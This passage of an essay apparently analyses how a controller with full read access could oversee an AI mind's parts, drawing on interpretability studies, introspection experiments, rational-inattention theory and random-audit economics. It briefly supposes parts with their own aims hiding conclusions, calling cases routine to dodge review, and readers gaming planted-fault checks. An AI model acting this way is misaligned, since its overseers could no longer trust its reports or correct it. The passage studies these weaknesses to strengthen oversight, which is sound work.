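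Lloyd's proof shows only that each general method of predicting people's decisions is slow for some decisions. It doesn't establish his further claim that predicting decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. Many systems allow shortcuts. For example, astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, as Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They conjecture that for most programs, anyone who reproduces the program's results must go through essentially the same steps. They tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but couldn't settle it.

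None of this prevents one agent from predicting another. In an example from *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Alice can predict Bob's choices if she has slightly more computing power than he does and doesn't tell him her prediction before he chooses. She could put it in a sealed envelope for him to open afterwards.

A controller that reads one of its parts is in Alice's position. If it forecasts that the part will finish a job late, it can withhold the forecast and later check whether it was right. If it sends the forecast to the part, the part may work faster and prove the forecast wrong, which may be the intended effect. But a controller that tries to predict the whole mind must also predict its own orders, so the limits on self-prediction apply.

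### When knowing one's choice gets in the way

Foresight about one's own choices can cause trouble even if it costs nothing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. A common way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is, given that one takes the action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is:

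P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, so the agent can't work out what the $10 would be worth.

Another agent in their survey knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It would then take the $5, and the second half of the statement would be trivially true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10 and in logic anything follows from a false condition. Löb's theorem makes this circular reasoning a valid proof, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

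People don't make this mistake, and an agent could evaluate its options in some other way. But Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an open problem how, in general, an agent that understands itself should reason about choices it won't make. A controller deciding whether to overrule a part faces this problem if it can already predict its own decision.

### A controller smaller than the mind around it

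Demski and Garrabrant call agents "embedded" if they are part of the world they act on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of all of it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

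A controller inside a mind is in Emmy's position relative to both the mind and the outside world. If it has a tenth of the mind's memory, it can't hold a full copy of the other nine tenths. It can read any piece, but it has to discard or summarise one to make room for another.

How much this matters depends on how repetitive the mind is. If 50 AI copies each have 100 gigabytes of weights and one gigabyte of context, they total 5,050 gigabytes. But if the weights are identical, the controller can store them once and hold everything in 150 gigabytes. The saving shrinks if the copies' weights change as they learn different things.

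An external controller can be larger than the mind it reads, as Hayek's more complex brain would be. Anyone who wanted to know what that controller was doing would need an even larger reader.

### What a part has already worked out

When a controller has full read access, the advantage a part can still have over it is more computation. A part that has more computing power, or has spent longer on a problem, may know what follows from data that the controller can read but hasn't had time to work through.

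This often doesn't harm the controller. If a part has spent 1,000 hours factoring a number and stored the factors, the controller can read them and check them with one multiplication. The part's calculation has increased the controller's usable information, as the note beside the two switches did.

Other results are harder to check. A part may spend 1,000 hours comparing plans and conclude that one is best, and there may be no short calculation that confirms this. The controller then has to trust the part, repeat much of its work or decide without the result. Trust is reasonable if the two have the same aims. But a part with different aims could run the comparison, keep only the conclusion that suits it and erase the rest. The controller could order the part to record every step, but would then have 1,000 hours of work to read.

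## How much of what is readable have people and machines managed to use?

Researchers who have tried to read brains and neural networks have fallen short for different reasons. Some lacked data because no instrument recorded something that mattered. Some had all the data but didn't know what to look for, much as someone who had never heard of binary numbers would struggle to recognise a circuit that adds them. Others knew what to look for but ran out of time or labour. Full read access supplies only data, so it helps most where missing data is the main obstacle.

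### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists can seldom check their methods against a known answer, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This was the processor in the Apple I, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches. A computer can use this map to simulate the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

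Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as an animal's behaviours. In one experiment, they removed a single transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 belong to general-purpose components such as adders and have no special connection with any game, but someone who found a similar result in a brain might claim to have discovered a cell specific to Donkey Kong.

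They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They show five with a strong relationship, but none of these directly helps set the brightness. They then used the timing of activity to infer which regions of the chip influence which. They correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, however, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

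The most successful method condensed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised the matches by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. None of the methods revealed that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, a cycle that most electrical engineering students could explain.

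The data were complete, so the study mainly lacked the right concepts. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understood binary encoding well might be able to search for an adder and find it. They also point out that starting up three games uses only some of the chip's abilities, and that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. An engineer who could write test programs would probably have learned much more. The study is therefore better evidence about neuroscientists' methods in 2017 than about how readable a chip can be.

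With complete data, anyone can predict what the chip will do by running the simulator, without knowing what an adder is. But the simulator was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, so a controller that relied on one like it would get its forecasts too late.

### A worm whose wiring biologists have mapped

The chip's map was enough for an exact simulation because engineers know precisely what a transistor does. Neurons are more varied than transistors. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their wiring in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) gives a fuller map but cautions that wiring alone may not be enough to understand what a nervous system does.

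Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the map could predict. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

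Randi and colleagues compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring map. Where the simulation predicted a large response, the measured response also tended to be larger, and neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other. But the simulation's R² for the sizes of the responses was below zero, which means its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average every time. The researchers then adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit their own measurements, and the agreement improved but was still poor.

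One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they aren't directly connected to. In 18 mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still not well. The map also doesn't always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites AIY because it also releases another.

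The main obstacle here is missing data. *Connectomes* (2026), a review of research on such maps, notes that a simulation built from a wiring diagram must get the sign and strength of each connection from another source. A controller reading an artificial neural network wouldn't have this problem, because the network's weights give both exactly. The worm is therefore a poor guide to what a controller with full read access could do.

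A good idea of what a circuit does can partly make up for missing data. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a simulation of tens of thousands of neurons in the fruit fly. The researchers took the wiring from a map, assumed that the circuit detects motion, and adjusted the unknown properties of the neurons until the simulation detected motion well. It then correctly predicted many of the responses of individual neurons to moving images. But this part of the brain also has other functions, and the researchers already knew that it detects motion.

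### What people can report about their own minds

People can observe some of their own mental states without instruments, but in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

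In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name various products. The word pairs doubled the share of students who named a related product, such as Tide detergent, from 10% to 20%. When asked why, the students usually mentioned something about the product, for instance that it was well known. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what makes people act, as an outside observer would have to.

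Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised the stockings study in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). A shopper may look at the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair to the previous favourite unless it seems worse. This shopper will tend to choose the last pair, but position affects the choice only through a series of comparisons. A shopper who said "This pair seemed the best" would then be accurately reporting the final comparison.

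Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected more broadly in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report quite reliably what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and that many errors arise because researchers ask for explanations afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a great deal about their current thoughts, feelings and plans.

The two sides therefore agree that introspection provides data about some mental states but not about everything that produced them. Worryingly, the shoppers in the stockings study didn't seem to notice this gap. Most gave a reason for preferring a pair when they could have said they didn't know. A controller that relied on its parts' explanations of themselves could get sincere, plausible and wrong answers even from parts that shared all its aims.

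### Ten bits a second

People also act on only a tiny fraction of the information that reaches them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They found similar rates for other tasks, such as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube.

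The senses take in an estimated one billion bits per second, 100 million times the 10 bits per second that a person can pass on. At the slower rate, passing on what arrives in one second would take about three years.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the figure for the senses includes predictable information and the figure for typing leaves it out. Neighbouring points in an image are usually similar, so much of what the eye takes in is redundant. If we counted typing the same way, treating 30 keys as equally likely, the typist would produce almost 50 bits per second. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate also ignores unconscious processing, such as the brain's control of movement.

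These objections reduce the gap between what people take in and what they deliberately do with it, but it remains very large. The brain already has the data, so the obstacle is limited processing capacity. Not all of the gap is a loss, since most of what a typist sees is irrelevant to the text.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers can easily collect data from artificial networks. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons in a mouse, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. The hard part is interpretability, which means using a network's weights and activations to find out what it computes.

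An obvious first step is to find out what activates each neuron, a unit in an artificial network that outputs one number. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to find "features", which are combinations of neurons that correspond more closely to single concepts.

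In March 2025, Anthropic used features to trace how its model Claude arrived at particular answers. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes a case in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". The researchers found that the word "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the line, and that Claude built the line to lead up to it. They had expected Claude to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

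Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits traced for a single prompt, even one of only tens of words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. At three hours per prompt, someone working 2,000 hours a year could study about 670 prompts and gain such insight from about 170 of them.

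The hours per prompt show a shortage of labour, but the failures on the other three quarters of prompts show that labour wasn't the only problem. The features were often unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that teams looking for features in the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well as features.

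### Reading the same neurons again

In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a description of a model's computations needs about as few neurons as features. They then built a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron without first training another network.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons were understandable all along and that researchers had misread the best-known evidence against this. He had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. They shared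 a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car.

Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses, and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. In each case, the data had been available, but he had lacked the right question or a dictionary.

The shares of neurons that researchers could understand have risen sharply, but the tests behind the figures differ.

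| Source of the figure | Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small one-layer language model | A person's rating, from 0 to 14 | The median neuron scored 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | The most generous measure of whether an explanation fits | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 random neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of neuron poles |

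A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". He reports that about another 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be before he ignores it.

The most informative comparison is the one within GPT-2 XL, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). The network's weights were the same in 2026 as in 2023, so any real improvement must have come from better tools and ideas. Random sampling of the 500 neurons could shift the 70% by only about four percentage points. The change in the test could matter much more, since a neuron may have one main meaning that a short written explanation fails to capture. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about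 the headline figures, which compare different networks as well as different tests.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, isn't convinced that the overall picture has changed much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he thinks that Cammarata is too quick to say a neuron has one meaning, and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. In the Hindustan Times article, he raised a deeper worry that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so a complete list of what each neuron does would leave many pairs unchecked. Most pairs probably don't matter, but a reader would need a way to find the ones that do.

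Changes to the networks themselves have also made them easier to read. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they understood almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn, so the gain in readability was unintended. The result suggests that the designer of a mind can make its parts easier to read without making them work less well, although this evidence comes from one small image network.

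### What a description of a neuron is good for

A description may sound convincing and still be wrong, so a better test is how well someone can use it to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Another model then used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

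That is a fairly easy test. A description such as "responds to Colorado" is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a random one, even if the neuron responds to western American states in general. In a harder test, the judging model had to simulate a neuron's activity word by word. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activity in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that their procedure could repair.

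The 73% applies only when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues justify focusing on strong activity by showing that the rest contributes little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But a small average increase can hide large effects in the rare cases that matter to a controller looking for unusual behaviour.

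In work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model makes the name "John" more likely both when the subject is the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it is the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description based on what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks much simpler when described by its effect on the output than by what activates it.

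In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so changing a few seldom makes it get the fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, and a reader can still recognise them.

Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether this is useful in practice. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. So understanding individual neurons may not be the best approach for a controller that knows what it is looking for and has examples. Neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately modified models, where the auditor could compare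 each neuron with the same neuron in the original model and concentrate on the differences.

### Can a language model notice a change in its own state?

If a model could report its own internal states accurately, a controller would have less to read. To test whether a model's reports are accurate, researchers need to know what state it is in, so they create one. They record the activations that go with a concept, such as "bread", and add them to the model's activations while it is processing something else. Then they ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. They also ask when they have injected nothing, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would appear to detect every injection.

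Anthropic first reported results of this kind in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. The publicly released versions of Claude almost never reported a thought that wasn't there. Models trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

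Other researchers have since found similar abilities in models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma3-27B on 500 concepts. When the researchers used the injection layer and strength that worked best, the model detected 242 of the concepts in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. The ability therefore varies a lot with the concept, even under the best conditions.

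*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on 821 concepts. Neither gave a false alarm in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often correctly detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. A controller that received such a report would still have to read the model's internal states to find out what was wrong.

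In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), researchers injected a concept into the model's earlier context, before the question. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported an injection 0.3% of the time. When it had first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, this rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Perfect answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected would carry about 3.2 bits of information. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it.

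Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also inspected the model's activations directly. Even when the model denied that anything had happened, its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection, though the last few layers weakened these signs. The experiment is good evidence that read access can reveal things a part's reports leave out, even when the part has no motive to hide them.

Even a low false-alarm rate may be too high for monitoring many parts. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 copies of a model are in an abnormal state, each reports it 40% of the time, and each normal copy gives a false alarm 0.6% of the time. The controller will receive about four true reports and six false ones, and will miss about six of the abnormal copies. An injected concept is also an artificial disturbance, and a model that detects one may be no better at explaining an ordinary decision, which the shoppers in Nisbett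 and Wilson's study failed to do correctly.

### How fast the obstacles are shrinking

The cost of labour has fallen fastest. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that having AI models describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open Llama model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. At the lowest price, each description costs less than a tenth of a cent. If neurons cost the same as features, describing all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL would cost less than $300. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used do more work on each neuron, so their descriptions probably cost more and are more reliable.

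A set of neuron descriptions needs to be made only once if the network stays the same. If a part keeps learning, its neurons may change their meaning, and the controller has to check the descriptions again. The controller must also work out what the active neurons mean for each decision, as Anthropic's researchers did by hand in 2025. Agents can now do much of that work too, but a falling price per neuron alone doesn't show how much a useful explanation of a decision costs.

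The shortage of concepts is shrinking too, though the rate is harder to measure. Taken at face value, the figures for GPT-2 XL rose about fortyfold in three years. But much of the recent work is on models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' own models, whose designs are secret. Its author expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

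In biology, by contrast, missing data is still a serious obstacle. Measurements of how signals travel through the worm's wiring came nearly four decades after the first map of that wiring, and they covered only two thirds of the pairs of neurons in its head. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) found that the groups of neurons in a simulation based on wiring differed from those that emerged from the measured signals.

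Meanwhile, AI models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it out, which makes it harder to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is far easier to read than activations are to interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Improvements in interpreting activations therefore have to make up for written reasoning becoming less useful.

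According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Much of this research involves watching for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and investigating the causes of incidents. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams can read every weight and activation of their companies' models, and they now put most of their effort into particular questions about those models.

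## Does a controller that reads everything only move the bottleneck?

Even researchers who can read every weight in a network have to choose which questions to study, because they don't have time for them all. The relocation claim is that any controller with full read access ends up in this position. A controller that depends on reports is short of information, because its parts can withhold what they know. Full read access removes that shortage but leaves the controller short of attention, the capacity to select information, interpret it and act on it. The claim doesn't settle whether the new shortage is as serious as the old one, which depends on how efficiently the controller uses its attention and whether it can get more.

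### What information consumes

Simon (1971) argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, much as rabbits consume lettuce, so he thought that the recipient bears most of its cost.

Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints a passage in which Simon asks friends to work out what their newspaper costs them, including the time they spend reading it. If a paper costs $2 and takes an hour to read, and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the full cost is $32. If the paper were free, the cost would still be $30. Similarly, read access saves a controller the effort of obtaining information but not the time it takes to read it.

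### What a controller with limited attention leaves unread

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) gave this idea a mathematical form. In its model, a decision-maker's observations can affect its actions only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory that grew out of this work. The theory assumes that all information is available but takes resources to process, as is the case for a controller with full read access.

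*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) writes out Sims's problem in full. In simplified notation, the decision-maker chooses how its action y will depend on the situation x so as to

maximise the average of U(y, x), subject to I(y; x) ≤ C

U is the payoff, I is Shannon's measure of how much information the actions carry about the situation, and C is the capacity in bits. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats people and machines as the same kind of decision-maker, except that a machine's designer chooses its capacity.

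Suppose a controller has to decide whether to stop or continue each of ten parts. Before it looks, both answers are equally likely to be right. The formula gives the following limits on how many decisions the controller can get right on average.

| Capacity, in bits | Correct decisions out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

With one bit, the controller does best by dividing it among all ten parts, a tenth of a bit each. If it used the whole bit on one part and guessed about the rest, it would get only 5.5 right on average. But the theory assumes that a decision-maker can obtain any kind of signal, including one that carries only a tenth of a bit. A real controller may have to read most of what a part is doing to form even a rough impression, so it will often do worse than the figures in the table.

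Sometimes the best policy is not to look at all. Suppose each bit of attention costs λ, which may simply be the value of using it elsewhere. A part has a fault with probability p, where p is below one half, and a wrong decision in either direction costs s. A condition that Maćkowiak and colleagues give for the best policy implies that the controller should leave the part alone without reading anything if

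s/λ ≤ log₂((1 − p)/p)

If one part in ten has a fault, the right-hand side is about 3.2. If one in a hundred does, it is about 6.6, so reading is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong decision is more than 6.6 times the penalty for using one bit of attention. A controller of 1,000 such parts could therefore be right to read none of them, even though about ten would have faults. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the same theory to explain why people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics.

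### Adding more readers

The obvious remedy is to use more readers, which works well when the controller's task splits into separate checks. To find out whether any of 1,000 parts has exceeded its memory limit, the controller can assign one reader to each part. Checking them all then takes no longer than checking one, and the only drawback is the extra computation.

It works less well if the controller has to decide which of 1,000 jobs to run first on a shared machine. No reader can decide that from one job alone, so the readers have to communicate and combine what they find, which brings back aggregation delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that n units need n(n − 1) links to deal with each other directly, but only n links to a central hub. For 50 readers, that is 2,450 links without a hub and 50 with one. But everything then passes through the hub, where attention is again scarce.

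Each reader is also a new part that somebody has to direct. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which groups of language models often failed to beat a single capable model, and sometimes gave less accurate answers. Adding readers therefore doesn't guarantee a better joint answer, though results from the systems of that time don't show that groups of readers must fail.

### Readers that summarise

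A controller can save more attention if its readers pass on less than they take in. According to Simon, a new unit or computer reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention* quotes his further advice to designers, who usually start with the information a system will supply. He thought the crucial question was how much information the system would let them withhold from everyone else.

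A summariser is therefore useful because of what it leaves out, and the controller has to rely on it to leave out the right things. The controller could appoint a second reader to check the summariser, but that reader might also make mistakes or have aims of its own. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because the guards couldn't be trusted either.

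The regress need not be expensive. Suppose the readers take W hours to summarise everything, and checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time it took to produce. Checking the summaries takes cW hours, checking those checks takes c²W, and so on. If c is below one, the total, including the summaries themselves, is

W + cW + c²W + … = W/(1 − c)

With W = 10,000 and c = 0.1, the layers of checking take 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 hours. The work and the checking together take about 11,100 hours, and a controller with an hour to spare can do the last layer itself. With c = 0.9, the total approaches 100,000 hours, and it takes 88 layers to reach one that can be done in an hour. If checking takes as long as producing (c = 1), the layers never shrink to a size that the controller can handle.

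The size of c depends on the kind of mistake. If a summary states that a part changed a file on Tuesday, a checker can quickly look up that change. But to find out whether the summary omits anything important, the checker may have to read everything the summariser read, so c is often close to one for omissions. The controller most needs to worry about omissions, because summarising requires leaving things out.

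The regress can also stop if the readers share the controller's aims. Hurwicz contrasts Juvenal with Plato, who thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. Loyal readers still make mistakes, but they don't try to hide them from checks, so a random sample of their summaries should be representative. If the controller rereads the sources of 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no serious omission, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the summaries have one. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of summaries, but if there are 100,000, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 summaries with serious omissions.

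Using several loyal readers on the same material helps only if they overlook different things. If two readers each miss 10% of the important facts independently, together they miss 1%. Two copies of the same AI model may overlook the same facts, and together could still miss almost 10%.

When readers may be disloyal, the controller must give them a reason to work. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes a monitor responsible for its own monitoring, even if monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what it observes. A controller could similarly plant faults, perhaps by ordering a few parts to misbehave, and reward the readers that report them. Because the controller knows where it planted the faults, it can grade the readers without rereading their material. But a reader could pass by looking only for the kinds of fault the controller tends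 to plant, and the controller can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

### Letting parts pass up the exceptions

A controller can let the parts handle ordinary cases and pass the rest up to it, so that it doesn't have to read about every case. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows that this is a natural arrangement when matching problems with the people who can solve them is difficult. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists handle the harder or more unusual ones.

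A controller can save a lot of time by handling only the cases its parts can't solve. Suppose 1,000 parts each handle 60 cases an hour, and the controller needs a minute per case. Handling all 60,000 cases from a single hour would take it 1,000 hours. If the parts pass up one case in a thousand, it receives 60 cases an hour and can just keep up. If they later learn to solve half of those, the controller can oversee twice as many parts.

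The result then depends on who decides what counts as an exception. The parts are the natural choice because they know most about their own cases. This works if a part can tell that it is stuck, but not if it has misunderstood a problem it believes it has solved, or doesn't realise that a routine change affects another part. A part with its own aims could also call a case routine to avoid sending it to the controller.

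The controller could write the rule itself, for example by asking to see any job that will take more than an hour. Such a rule covers only what the controller foresaw, and Hayek's local knowledge consists largely of circumstances that nobody at the centre would think to list. The controller could instead have a separate reader pick out the exceptions, but that reader would have to read all 60,000 cases, and the controller would still have to check what the reader left out.

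Unlike a head office, a controller with read access can base its rule for choosing which cases to review on a part's internal states instead of its reports. For example, it can ask to see any case in which the part's forecast suddenly changed. After a failure, it can also go back through the part's records and improve the rule. Both methods require the controller to know which internal states are signs of trouble.

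Reading routine cases at random is a slow way to find the exceptions that a rule misses. Suppose one in 2,000 of the cases marked routine, or about 30 an hour, should have gone to the controller. At a minute per case, the controller would have to read for an average of 33 hours to find one.

### Checking a few parts at random

Defenders of read access can reply that the controller doesn't need to read everything. If the parts know that it can inspect any of them at any time, they have a reason to behave even when it isn't looking. A few spot checks might then prevent most of the misbehavior that complete supervision would.

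Suppose a part gains g by misbehaving if the controller doesn't detect it, and loses F if the controller does. If the chance of detection is d, misbehaving brings the part an average of (1 − d)g − dF. The part has nothing to gain by misbehaving when this is zero or less, which requires

d ≥ g/(g + F)

With g = 1 and F = 9, the chance of detection must be at least 10%. A controller with 1,000 parts can then inspect 100 of them and leave the other 900 unread, as long as the parts can't predict which ones it will inspect.

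Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies such checks in the case of a firm that alone knows how much its project has earned. An investor can find out for certain, but only at a cost. If checks follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The firm promises a fixed sum, and the investor checks only if the firm declares that it can't pay. The firm has no reason to lie about this, because the check would expose it.

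Townsend then shows that random checks can do better. Suppose the firm earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and owes the investor 60 after a good year and 30 after a bad one. In a good year, an honest firm keeps 40. If it falsely reports a bad year, it keeps 70 unless the investor checks and takes everything, so lying either gains it 30 or loses it 40. If the firm cares only about its average earnings, the investor can make lying unprofitable by checking 30/70, or about 43%, of the bad years it reports. Townsend observes that bank examiners and companies also check at random.

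A harsher penalty allows fewer checks. If F rises from 9 to 99 in the earlier example, the required chance of detection falls from 10% to 1%. Townsend finds that if the worst punishment is bad enough, the rate of checks can come as close to zero as the investor likes. It can't reach zero, since lying would then carry no risk. Bohren and Kravitz trace similar advice about very rare inspections to Gary Becker's 1968 and Serge-Christophe Kolm's 1973 theories of crime.

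### When an inspection may fail

Townsend's checks always reveal the truth. A controller may inspect a part and not understand what it sees, so the chance of detection is the share of parts it inspects, i, multiplied by the share of inspections it understands, u. The condition becomes

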